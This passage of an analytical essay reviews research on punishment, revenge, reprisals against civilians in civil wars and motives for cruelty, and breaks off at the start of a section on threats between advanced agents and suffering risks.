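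Revenge probably explains part of the punishment of cooperators. Players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Anger can therefore protect a free rider from punishment, just as it can protect an honest person from thieves. The kidnapper in Selten's model also gets angry over money he has no right to.

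Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. The participants were all students of similar age and class, so the contrast probably isn't due to different kinds of people taking part. But countries with weak courts differ from others in many ways, and the study's 16 cities are too few to separate the effects of those differences.

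### Whether people who punish end up better off

In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues paired 104 students for repeated games, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. Players could cooperate, take one unit from their partner, or pay one unit to make the partner lose four. The option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21 to 52 per cent in one version and from 43 to 60 per cent in another. It didn't raise average earnings, because both players lost money when one punished the other.

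In a game studied by Dreber and colleagues, players who punished most tended to earn least, and in one version the five highest earners never punished. Successful players responded to a selfish move by refusing to cooperate, while less successful ones punished it, which sometimes led the two players to punish each other repeatedly. The researchers suggest that costly punishment may have evolved to force people to submit rather than to get them to cooperate.

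This is a weak test of Frank's argument, since players knew nothing about a new partner's past. Hot-tempered players paid each time they punished someone but couldn't frighten anyone in advance. The games were also short. When Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton ran a group game for 50 rounds in 2008, groups that could punish eventually earned more than those that couldn't, because they no longer needed to punish much.

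People who punish may also gain the trust of those who see them do it. In experiments by Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016, *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*), one player could pay to punish someone who had been selfish to a third person. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. Players entrusted more money to punishers, who did return more of it. Medical News Today reports that the effect weakened when players could show their good character by helping instead.

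Being known as trustworthy is different from being known as dangerous to rob. Some psychologists think that people who punish on someone else's behalf also show that they will retaliate when harmed themselves, which would be closer to Frank's argument.

### Spite, excess and feuds

People may punish for reasons that weaken deterrence. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* reports that people punished a cheat only if he ended up with more money than they did. If that is generally true, a poor thief has little to fear from a rich victim. Punishment in Herrmann's game cost the punisher less money than it cost his target, so it could also appeal to anyone who wanted to come out ahead. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* (2018) finds that when people could compensate a victim instead, punishment was associated with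 an angry temperament rather than an unselfish one.

Anger also doesn't match the level of punishment needed for deterrence. In 2002 Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson asked people to set sentences for various crimes. The sentences depended mainly on how wrong the crime seemed and hardly at all on how difficult it was to detect, although a harsher penalty is needed to deter a crime that is rarely detected. In a 2016 field experiment in Germany, Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues had actors drop litter in front of strangers. People were no more likely to confront someone who dropped a lot than someone who dropped a little, and they were more worried that the person who dropped a lot would retaliate.

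If two families would each avenge any killing, both have good reason not to commit the first. More certain revenge deters deliberate murder better, but it also leads to more deaths after an unplanned killing. Suppose that a young man kills someone in a drunken quarrel, and each death then leads to another 90 per cent of the time. The feud will kill ten people on average, counting the first. If revenge followed only half the time, the average would be two.

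Each side usually thinks it is only getting even. In 2003 Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers, and told each to press as hard as the other just had. The force rose by more than a third at each turn, because people feel their own push less than an equal push from someone else.

The Kanun, the customary law of northern Albania, came to allow a victim's relatives to kill any man in the killer's family. This gave families a reason to restrain their violent members, but a peaceful cousin could do little to protect himself except stay indoors. The Kanun also provided for truces and mediators, presumably because people knew that anger alone wouldn't end a feud.

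Anthropologists disagree about whether avengers have more children. In 1988 Napoleon Chagnon reported that Yanomamö men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing had about three times as many children as other men. Critics objected that the killers were older on average and that he had left out men who died in the fighting. In 2009 Stephen Beckerman and colleagues studied 95 warriors among the Waorani of Ecuador and found that the more aggressive ones had less reproductive success. Both studies counted raiding as well as retaliation, so neither isolates the effect of a readiness to retaliate.

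### What would replace anger

Someone with another means of commitment could deter people without anger. He could commit to finding out who had injured him, punishing only that person, doing no more harm than deterrence required, and stopping if the offender made amends. Courts try to do roughly this. Herrmann and colleagues see revenge against cooperators as a further reason why modern societies leave punishment to the state. If a public prosecutor took up the briefcase case and the owner didn't have to attend, the thief would have reason to fear prosecution even if the owner were calm.

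Such a commitment still has to be visible. Thieves who can't see it or don't believe it may be more afraid of an angry face. Nuclear deterrence may also rest partly on fear of enraged survivors.

A kidnapper would give up his temper for a different reason. Anger is a rather weak threat. The kidnapper in the table gets $200,000 because he might kill the hostage. If he could visibly commit to killing the hostage unless the family met his demand in full, he could ask for almost $1,000,000. The family would pay, and the hostage would live. But if he overestimated what the family could pay, the hostage would certainly die, whereas the angry kidnapper would kill at most one time in four.

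## Whether violence against civilians subdues insurgents, evidence since 2006

An army may shell a village out of anger after an ambush, or to prevent more ambushes. Earlier accounts of reprisals relied mostly on what commanders and guerrillas thought the killing had achieved. Since 2006 researchers have compared places that an army attacked with similar places it left alone, and their results conflict.

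### Why an army needs to know whom to punish

Much of this research responds to an argument by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He calls violence selective when the attacker tries to establish that each victim is guilty, and indiscriminate when the attacker punishes people for belonging to a family, village or nation. An army may use either kind to stop people from helping its enemy, but only selective violence lets people stay safe by obeying.

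Suppose a village has 1,000 adults, 100 of whom help the guerrillas, and an army kills 50 people there. Death (H) counts as 100.

| How the army chooses | Helpers killed | Others killed | p | q | (p − q)H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a list that is 90 per cent right | 45 | 5 | 45% | 0.6% | 44 |
| At random | 5 | 45 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| At random, after the helpers have fled | 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.6% | −6 |

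A villager gains by no longer helping the guerrillas only if C, what he loses by turning them away, is less than the figure in the last column. In the first row, he will give up a lot to get off the list. In the second, q has risen to equal p, as it nearly did under German reprisals. In the third, he is safer with the guerrillas, even if he dislikes them.

Kalyvas illustrates the third row with Poland under German occupation. Members of the underground often had better identity papers than other people, rehearsed answers for the police, and friends who would try to bribe officials if a member was arrested. People outside the underground took fewer precautions because they expected their innocence to protect them.

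Selective killing can still happen on a large scale. Kalyvas cites an estimate that the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in fifteen years.

An army usually gets its lists of suspects from local people, who will talk only if it can protect them afterwards. After a raid on a Vietcong village in 1969, an American soldier said the insurgents would be back in control that night. An army without informers can still shell a village. In the chapter *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence*, Kalyvas argues that armies use such indiscriminate violence mainly because it takes far fewer resources than finding the guilty. Siroky and Dzutsati (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, suggest that governments are more likely to use it in forests and in areas where one local ethnic group predominates, since information is harder to get there.

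Kalyvas claimed that indiscriminate violence backfires in civil wars, but he called this a conjecture. Although he had many examples, nobody could say how many people would have joined the rebels if the army had held its fire.

### Sharing a district or fighting for it

Kalyvas took an army's control of an area as given, but armies and rebels often bargain over it, sometimes without speaking. In one Vietnamese village, for example, the government's militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) combines his argument with Fearon's theory that wars happen when bargaining fails.

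In their model, the army's degree of control equals its chance of identifying the right person when somebody informs for the rebels. If a villager would gain as much by informing as he would lose by dying, he informs unless the army has more than a 50 per cent chance of catching him. If the army loses 60 when information reaches the rebels and another 20 when it kills the wrong person, killing a suspect is worthwhile only if the army is right more than 25 per cent of the time. On these figures, the army kills when its control is between 25 and 50 per cent. Below that range it lets suspects go, and above it the army deters informers without killing anyone.

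In the model, the army kills only after someone has informed, so the model leaves out the rise in q. Where control is weak, violence fails to deter because p is low.

Now suppose the district is worth 100 and each side would have an even chance in a battle for the whole of it. If the army loses, it gets nothing, and people then inform against it freely. A battle also costs it 5, so fighting is worth 50 − 30 − 5, or 15. If it shares the district equally, it gets 50 but has to deal with informers. Half the time it kills the right person, and half the time it kills an innocent one and loses 80, so sharing is worth 10. The army fights. (If a battle would cost the rebels 10, they expect 70 from fighting and won't accept less than half the district, since stronger army control would also stop people informing.)

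If the army lost 15 instead of 5 in a battle, fighting would be worth only 5 to it, so it would share the district and kill suspects. Making battles less attractive would then lead to the killing of civilians, even though neither side had made a mistake. Kikuta and colleagues point to Colombia, where a ceasefire reduced fighting between armed groups but may have allowed them to kill civilians. They also warn that sanctions against killing civilians could lead to more battles.

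Their model also casts doubt on some of the evidence for Kalyvas's theory. If armies accept partial control mainly where they expect killing to work, researchers who compare areas will overstate how much partial control increases killing.

### Russian shelling in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) provides the best-known evidence against the view that indiscriminate violence backfires. Lyall studied Russia's war against separatist guerrillas in Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia. Between June 2000 and December 2005, artillery at two Russian bases, Shali and Khankala, hit 73 of the 147 towns and villages within range. Lyall counted 159 strikes, which killed at least 265 people.

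Lyall argues that much of the Russian shelling was close to random. This matters because comparing shelled villages with others would mislead if the Russians had targeted the most rebellious ones. The gunners at Shali, who did 71 per cent of the shelling, followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times and places, even with no sign of the enemy, to make it dangerous for insurgents to move about. The soldiers at Khankala were often drunk, and one Russian commander said that his men fired a few shells, claimed combat pay and got drunk again. Eight village characteristics, including population, poverty and altitude, were barely better than a coin toss at predicting which villages the Russians hit.

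Lyall still worried that officers knew something about particular villages, so he paired each shelled village with an unshelled one that was similar, including in recent insurgent attacks and Russian search operations. For instance, he paired Sharo-Argun, where a shell killed one person in June 2005, with Guni, another poor mountain village with no recent attacks. He then compared the average number of insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

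| | Attacks before | Attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference of 0.51 attacks is 24 per cent of the earlier level in the shelled villages. Over all 159 strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136. Lyall estimates that this saved about 71 soldiers' lives on the Russian side.

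Lyall found no sign that insurgents had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. Attacks fell by about 7 per cent in villages within five kilometres of a shelled one, and by about 6 per cent near the matched villages. He also checked whether revenge was merely delayed, but when insurgents did attack after a strike, their first attack was most likely to come within two weeks.

The result is hard to explain by individual deterrence, because random fire makes p and q equal. Lyall suggests that villagers acted together, pressing insurgents to stop or siding with the Russians because the insurgents couldn't protect them. Chechen fighters mostly operated in groups based in their own villages, so they had reason to listen to their neighbours. But Lyall had no direct data on such pressure. Brute force may also explain some of the fall. The shelling left so many unexploded shells in the woods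 that aid agencies had to send firewood to four heavily forested districts, and guerrillas had to cross the same woods.

Lyall cautions against extending his result beyond 90 days or reading it as advice. He calls such shelling morally abhorrent, and he points out that the Russians never tried to win people over, so he couldn't compare shelling with that approach.

A second study of the same war, published in 2010, compared search operations by Russian soldiers with similar ones by Chechens who fought for Russia. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent more after the Chechen operations. Chechen soldiers could more easily identify insurgents and credibly threaten the people who helped them, which fits Kalyvas's argument about information.

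### Avengers who waited

Souleimanov and Siroky challenged Lyall's time limit in *Random or Retributive?* (2016). They separated random violence from retributive violence, which was meant to punish a village, and used detailed accounts from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005 to trace how victims' relatives and local insurgents responded.

After retributive violence, the avengers waited at least nine months and struck somewhere else, because an attack near home would have brought the Russians back to their village. After random violence, they had no such reason to go elsewhere and attacked in the same area after at least six months. Lyall's 90-day comparison would have missed both kinds of attack.

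A shelling that prevented half an attack within three months but led to one extra attack a year later would have left the Russians worse off. Accounts from villages can show that such revenge happened, but they are poor evidence of how much there was, because people who considered joining the insurgents and stayed home are harder to find. Lyall had made this objection to earlier research. The shelling he studied was mostly random, so following the same pairs of villages for longer would be a fair test of delayed revenge, though the Russians shelled some villages again in the meantime.

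### American bombing in Vietnam

The United States and its allies bombed in and around South Vietnamese villages where the Vietcong and the government were competing for control. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, combined records of where nearly every bomb fell with repeated ratings of who controlled each of more than 10,000 hamlets. Over six months, hamlets that were bombed more moved further towards Vietcong control. Because pilots didn't choose targets at random, Kocher and his colleagues also compared similar hamlets and used other statistical methods to adjust for this, and the result held.

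Kocher and colleagues give two possible reasons why their result differs from Lyall's. One is that the Vietcong had a central party organisation and outside help, so villagers could put less pressure on them than on Chechen fighters. The other is that the studies measured different things, since a village may see few attacks either because the insurgents have lost it or because they control it completely. Lyall replies to the second point that insurgents inside Chechnya seldom attacked civilians, so the fall in attacks was unlikely to mean that they no longer needed to frighten people into helping them.

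The economists Dell and Querubin found a better way to separate the effect of bombing from the reasons for it. During the Vietnam War, American officials used a computer to turn answers to questions about each hamlet into a security score, which it rounded to a whole grade. Air planners used the grades in choosing targets, so two hamlets with almost identical scores could be rounded to different grades and receive different amounts of bombing. By comparing such hamlets, Dell and Querubin found that bombing strengthened the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They estimated that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a hamlet had a Vietcong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 per cent.

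They also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. American marines on one side put more effort into living among villagers and helping them, while the army on the other relied on firepower. The army's approach seems to have led to more attacks and worse opinions of the Americans, although other differences between the two forces may have contributed.

Bombing and shelling didn't always help the Vietcong. A Vietcong official quoted by Kalyvas said the movement grew weaker where shelling was frequent, because its organisers needed quiet to spread propaganda. Lyall notes that heavy shelling in Dinh Tuong province drove people into government camps and deprived the insurgents of support. Emptying the countryside this way is closer to brute force than to coercion.

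### Demolished houses and long memories

During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the Israeli army demolished the family homes of suicide bombers and other militants as punishment. It also demolished houses as a precaution because of their location, for example if gunmen might use them for cover. In 2015 the economists Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor compared the two policies, using monthly figures for each Palestinian district from 2000 to 2005. When punitive demolitions rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically varied, the number of suicide attackers from an average district fell by about 12 per cent. A rise of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions was followed by an increase of about 49 per cent.

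They read this as support for selective violence. By Kalyvas's definition, however, punishing a family for one member's act is collective, and the bomber is already dead when the house is demolished. The threat may work because a potential bomber cares about his parents and can protect them by not attacking. A family whose house is demolished because it overlooks a road could have done nothing to save it, so for them q is as high as p. The deterrent effect was also short-lived. An Israeli army committee concluded in 2005 that the resentment demolitions caused outweighed their benefits, and the army largely stopped punitive demolitions until 2014.

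In 2019 Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov examined eight decades of political behaviour in Ukrainian districts after the famine of 1932 to 1934, when Stalin's grain seizures and collective punishments starved more than three million people. Districts that had suffered more were more loyal to Moscow than other districts when it could credibly punish opposition, but more hostile when that threat faded.

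Two years earlier, they and Sebastian Schutte had studied western Ukraine, where the Soviet police broke a nationalist revolt in the 1940s by deporting more than 250,000 people to Siberia. Decades later, pro-Russian parties won fewer votes in places that had lost more people to deportation. The deportations might have looked like a success in a study that ended in the 1950s.

### Forty insurgencies compared

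The Dupuy Institute's *Is Your Washroom Breeding Bolsheviks?* compares whole wars, using 40 insurgencies between 1948 and 2009.

| Civilians killed each year per 100,000 people | Insurgencies | Government won | Insurgents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | 14 | 79% | 14% |
| 9 to 57 | 21 | 43% | 38% |
| 116 to 624 | 5 | 20% | 60% |

This is a correlation, and governments may kill more people because they are losing. The institute's conclusion also covers civilians killed by insurgents. The sample is small, and if death rates and outcomes were unrelated, a pattern at least this strong would still turn up about 11 per cent of the time. The institute misreads this as an 89 per cent chance that the pattern isn't due to luck. The results were less consistent when it compared the rules armies fought under. Governments won about 75 per cent of the time under both strict and "brutal" rules, but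 about 40 per cent under merely unrestricted ones.

### Why the results differ

Brandsch (2020), in *Killing Civilians in Civil War*, reviewed the research and found more studies in which indiscriminate violence strengthened resistance than in which it helped the attacker. Counting studies can't settle the question, because the studies cover different periods, places and kinds of violence.

The period over which the effects of violence are measured matters most in Chechnya and Ukraine. An officer whose superiors judge him on this quarter's attacks may have good reason to shell a village, even if the victims' sons later fight his successor. Foresight made Kreps and Wilson's conqueror more willing to destroy a city, but it could make this officer less willing to shell a village, because he would consider how many people would later seek revenge.

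Revenge is also hard to measure when people from a shelled village attack somewhere far from home. Their own village looks quiet, and the village they attack looks more rebellious than it was. If that second village is used as the comparison, the shelling appears more effective than it was. Lyall's check of neighbouring villages would detect this only when the attackers travelled a short distance.

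The effect of violence against civilians also depends heavily on whether an army can cut an area off from its rivals. Kalyvas thinks random terror may work for a dictator because his subjects have nobody else to turn to. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men to guard 43,000 square miles with more than 1,500 villages, so a frightened villager could easily find partisans to join. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, which is less than a fifth the size.

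The word "indiscriminate" covers several ways in which armies choose their victims. Brandsch separates arbitrary violence, which follows no visible rule, from "group-selective" violence, which punishes a village or tribe for what its members have done. Group-selective violence gives other villages a way to stay safe. In November 1941, after partisans killed three German soldiers in the Ukrainian village of Baranivka, a German company picked ten men at random, shot them and burned most of the houses. This gave the survivors reason to hate the Germans, but Brandsch argues that the army may have accepted that in order to frighten nearby villages.

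If he is right, comparing attacked villages with their neighbours can miss the main effect. Lyall's comparison villages lay within range of the same guns, and people there would have known what had happened to the others. His figures measure what changed when shells hit one village instead of another, but they can't show whether Chechnya as a whole would have seen more or fewer insurgent attacks without the shelling.

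## Motives for cruelty and what better reasoning does to each

An officer who shells a village may want to frighten insurgents, avenge a friend, punish people he thinks are guilty, or enjoy himself. The villagers suffer equally in each case, but better reasoning would change some of these motives more than others.

In a 1997 book on evil, the psychologist Roy Baumeister gave four main reasons why people harm others. Some do it for gain, as robbers do. Some have a high opinion of themselves and attack anyone who challenges it. Some are idealists who think their cause requires it, and a few enjoy it. He thought people usually act on these motives only when their self-control fails. Henderson, in *Unmasking Malevolence*, a newsletter that summarises the book, notes that 91 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women report having vividly imagined killing someone, though hardly any of them do it.

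Nell, in *Cruelty's rewards* (2006), gave enjoyment a larger role and traced it to hunting, where a predator excited by blood and struggling would have had an advantage. In his view, early humans inherited this excitement and later used cruelty to punish, entertain and keep power. Ainslie (2006), in *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy*, replied that the thrill of a hunt is different from savouring a victim's suffering. A cat may enjoy catching a mouse without caring whether the mouse suffers. Kosloff, Greenberg and Solomon (2006), in *Considering the roles of affect and culture*, doubted that violence is enjoyable in itself. They argued that people enjoy it when their culture gives it meaning, such as a heroic victory over evil.

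In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violence has a moral motive, meaning that the attacker feels entitled or obliged to hurt someone to put a relationship right, as when a gang avenges one of its members. They don't approve of such violence, but they think the moral feeling causes it and isn't just an excuse people make afterwards.

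### How common each motive is

The Marshall Project's *Can Violence Be Virtuous* (2015), an interview with Fiske, attributes more than half of urban homicides to feuds between individuals or groups. That would support his theory if feuds were clearly morally motivated, but Baumeister could explain a killing over an insult as wounded pride. According to Times Higher Education, Fiske and Rai suggest that an armed robber may be trying to raise his standing among his peers or correct an injustice. If armed robbery can count as moral violence, it is hard to think of a crime that couldn't. In *The prevailing wisdom* (2014), Fiske and Rai accept that people usually have several motives at once.

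Baumeister and two colleagues concluded in 1996 that only a minority of violence is a rational attempt to gain or protect something material. But such violence can account for a larger share of victims than of violent acts, because one calculated order like Keitel's can kill more people than thousands of fights.

*What is malevolence*, an essay on cruel and selfish personality traits, reports answers from more than 37,000 people. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. These people say they would accept harm to themselves in order to hurt someone else. But many may have been thinking of someone who had wronged them, so the answers don't distinguish sadism from revenge.

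Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether some students would choose to be cruel. They offered 71 psychology students four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs in a converted coffee grinder, handing the bugs to the experimenter to kill, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring ice water. The bugs had names such as Muffin and Tootsie, and the grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Just over half the students chose to kill the bugs or help kill them. Some may have done so only because they hated the idea of cleaning toilets, so the choice alone doesn't show sadism. But students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying other people's pain were more likely to choose killing. Among high scorers, those who chose to kill bugs reported more pleasure than those who didn't.

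In a second experiment, 71 students could blast an opponent with noise, although the opponent never blasted them. Some had to earn each blast by counting letters in pages of nonsense. Sadism was the only trait that predicted who would do this work, after allowing for narcissism, psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsive behaviour) and a manipulative outlook. This is the best evidence here that some people will give up time and effort to hurt an innocent person, but it is weak because only 39 students had to work for their blasts, and a link this strong would turn up about 8 per cent of the time if sadism made no difference.

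*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019), a larger set of eight studies with 2,255 people, also linked sadism to aggression against innocent targets. Sadists enjoyed being aggressive only if they thought the target was suffering, and their mood got worse afterwards. Chester suggests they may then look for another victim to feel better, as a heavy drinker may treat a hangover with another drink.

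The questionnaires used in such studies are rough measures. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* reports that scores on one standard scale of everyday sadism correlated only 0.13 with pleasure at descriptions of emotional harm. The scores therefore account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in that pleasure between people.

People who aren't sadists can enjoy hurting someone too. *Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression* (Quansah and Gagnon, 2023) describes experiments in which students who had been rejected felt better after taking it out on a voodoo doll. The enjoyment may also grow with repetition. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* cites another bug-killing study, in which killing more bugs at the start led to more favourable changes in mood. If the same is true of hurting people, a soldier who at first hurts them only because he was ordered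 to could come to enjoy it.

### Mixed motives in a police battalion

On 13 July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101 killed some 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland. The battalion was a German unit of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from the Hamburg area. Before the killing began, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, said that older men who didn't feel up to it could stand aside, and about a dozen did.

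West German prosecutors questioned 210 members of the battalion in the 1960s, and the historian Christopher Browning used their testimony in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Trapp had given the men a moral reason to kill by reminding them of the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Ambition also mattered. One lieutenant who refused to take part said he had a family business and didn't need a career in the police. Many of the others said they hadn't wanted to look weak or leave the shooting to their comrades. This fear of losing face partly resembles threatened pride, but Baumeister's four motives don't cover it well.

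At Łomazy a month later, a drunken officer made elderly Jewish men crawl naked towards the grave and had his sergeants beat them with clubs before they died. Browning concluded that some of the policemen came to enjoy the killing and that a minority kept avoiding it.

In 1996 the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same testimony to argue that the men killed because they believed Jews deserved to die. The men had good reason to hide any such belief from prosecutors, since German law treated racial hatred as a base motive that could make a killing murder. The dispute shows that even hundreds of interrogations can settle little about killers' motives when the killers know an honest answer might incriminate them.

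### How an observer could tell the motives apart

People's actions are often better evidence of their motives than their explanations are. An observer can look at who learns of the harm, whether it stops when the victim complies, and whether it continues when it achieves nothing.

| Motive | Who learns of the harm | If the victim complies | When the harm is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain through coercion | The people the threat is meant to move | It stops | It stops |
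| Threatened pride | Whoever saw the insult | It may stop after an apology | It continues until the attacker feels he has restored his standing |
| Moral conviction | Anyone likely to approve | It stops only if compliance makes up for the offence | It continues if he thinks the victim deserves it |
| Enjoyment | Perhaps nobody | It continues | It continues |

The beatings at Łomazy came with no demand, and the victims were about to die anyway. That points to enjoyment or hatred, although the officer may also have been showing off to his men.

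These signs can mislead. Someone who makes an example of a prisoner may go on hurting him after he gives in, because the threat is aimed at other people. *Understanding Sadism* distinguishes an intrinsic preference for more suffering from preferences that only look sadistic. The clearest sign of such an intrinsic preference would be someone secretly hurting people who have done nothing to him, even though he loses by it.

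The same punishment can also serve two motives. After army officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, the regime hanged some of the plotters with wire and filmed their deaths. News of the executions could frighten other officers. But *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) cites a claim by Hitler's minister Albert Speer that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Watching it again would not have deterred anyone. Speer's claim is weak evidence, however, because he spent years after the war improving his own reputation at Hitler's expense.

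### What better reasoning would change

Truer beliefs about what cruelty achieves stop a coercer from using it where he had overestimated its effect, but they can also lead him to use it where he had wrongly thought it useless. Suppose a tax collector beats 100 people a year, and only 30 of them pay as a result. If he learned which beatings worked, he would stop the other 70. But he might also discover 50 people he had been sparing who would pay if he beat them, and he would then beat 80 people a year. If he discovered 90 such people, he would beat 120.

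Better planning would help the collector threaten the people most likely to give way and publicise a few beatings so that he needed fewer overall. Self-control would help him keep his promise to leave people alone once they had paid, which lowers q and makes the threat to everyone else more effective.

Better reasoning should do more to reduce cruelty that comes from wounded pride. Baumeister and his colleagues found that the people most prone to this kind of violence have an inflated or unstable belief in their own superiority. If they saw themselves more accurately, they would have less to defend, and they might see that some insults were accidents. Self-control would give their anger time to pass, but it can also postpone revenge, as with the Chechen avengers who waited for months. A man whose temper protects him from thieves may also have a reason to keep it.

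Moral conviction depends partly on facts. Someone who wants to kill a neighbour for causing an illness by witchcraft should stop once he understands what caused the illness. But someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not it does any good, won't change his mind on learning that harsh punishment doesn't deter crime. Self-control can make things worse in such a person. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, praised his officers for having stayed "decent" while they carried out mass murder, and treated their revulsion as a weakness that discipline had overcome.

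Ainslie suggests that a person may be cruel to people whose vices tempt him, because sympathy for them would make the temptation harder to resist. On this view, he would have less need to be cruel if he had an easier way to resist.

How better reasoning affects a sadist depends on what he wants. If he hurts people to cheer himself up, he might stop on learning that he will feel worse afterwards. If he values their suffering for itself, his own mood matters less, and reasoning about means can only show him how to cause more suffering at less risk to himself. He may hurt fewer people if he fears prison, but only as long as that fear lasts.

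### Whether reasoning changes what people want

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that reasoning changes what people want, as well as helping them get it. If I ask you not to hurt me, I have to give a reason, and I can't just say that I am me, since you could say the same. If my reason is that pain is bad for me, it also applies to you and everyone else. Pinker thinks that people who are used to abstract argument find it harder to make an exception of themselves, and that reading about other lives widens people's sympathy.

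He points to the decline of slavery, judicial torture and the killing of witches, all of which lost support as people exposed the bad arguments for them. The history is suggestive, but other things were changing too, and Prussia had largely given up judicial torture before Beccaria wrote against it.

In his foreword to *Virtuous Violence*, Pinker agrees that most violent people believe they are serving a higher moral good. This partly supports his case, because someone who acts on a justification might listen to a better one. But it also means that moral reasoning has given people many of their reasons to kill.

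Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has his facts right and plans efficiently, but his preference still looks irrational. If it is irrational to ignore pain because of the day it happens, it may also be irrational to ignore it because somebody else feels it.

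The usual reply comes from David Hume, who argued in 1739 that reason can establish what is true and what causes what, but can't move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, Pinker's argument works on people who already have some sympathy or who want to justify themselves to others. A conqueror who never has to ask for mercy can follow every step and remain unmoved. A Humean would say that Parfit's man is peculiar but hasn't made a mistake.

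A moral realist may be right that the conqueror is wrong even if nobody can persuade him, but his victims need him to care. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues found that a small group of psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, so knowing what others consider wrong evidently isn't enough to make someone care.

Reasoning could have helped reduce violence over history, as Pinker argues, even if Hume was right that reason alone cannot motivate action. Most people have some sympathy and dislike looking unfair, so arguments can extend concerns they already have. The disagreement matters most for the few people who have neither motive.

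### Malevolent people who plan well

Althaus and Baumann worry about those few. They call people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They name Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples.

A common test for psychopathy measures two groups of traits. One includes cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other includes impulsiveness and quick anger. *What is malevolence* calls it somewhat reassuring that the two tend to go together, because reckless people are less likely to gain power and keep it. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people have the first group without the second. Their impulse control keeps them out of prison, where researchers find many of the psychopaths they study.

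Self-control could also make a sadist better at coercion. A besieged town has no reason to surrender to a sadist who will sack it either way, but a patient one can spare towns that surrender so that others will trust his terms. His threat to sack towns that refuse is credible because he would enjoy carrying it out. If he prefers a massacre to tribute, he can demand more than the town will accept.

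Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people to make threats more readily. In one study they cite, antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminals as in a comparison group, and 45 per cent of the criminals had convictions for robbery or extortion. Another study linked Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy to the use of hard tactics at work, including threats of punishment. Neither study is about rulers. Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence on the wider harm done by malevolent leaders as fairly weak, and acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm.

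Moral conviction doesn't rule out these traits. According to *What is malevolence*, Stalin probably had them to a high degree, yet he repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he held power. A questionnaire wouldn't reliably identify such people, because a clever sadist who wants power can deny that he enjoys hurting anyone. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that are harder to fake, perhaps by measuring how someone's brain responds to another person's pain. They acknowledge that a government could misuse such tests by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

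## Threats between advanced agents, arguments since 2017

Even a test for sadism that nobody could fake would miss an agent that makes others suffer only to win a negotiation. Three years before he and Althaus wrote about malevolent leaders, Baumann wrote in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that agents that threaten to harm others are an important source of s-risks. These are risks of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to the long-term future as a whole. Most people who have written about s-risks from threats have worked at or with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group formerly called the Foundational Research Institute, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

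The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, retells a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A small device runs a copy of a woman's mind, and a man called Matt wants her to manage the appliances in a house. When she refuses, he speeds up her simulated time, so that a few seconds for him are many months of solitary confinement for her. Matt makes her suffer to get her to work, not for its own sake, and doing so takes him almost no effort. The talk uses the story as an illustration and says it is virtually certain that nothing exactly like it will happen.

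The argument about threats draws on several essays and can be set out as five premises:

1. Powerful agents will have conflicting goals.
2. Some of them, or the people they act for, will care greatly about preventing suffering.
3. Creating suffering will be cheap.
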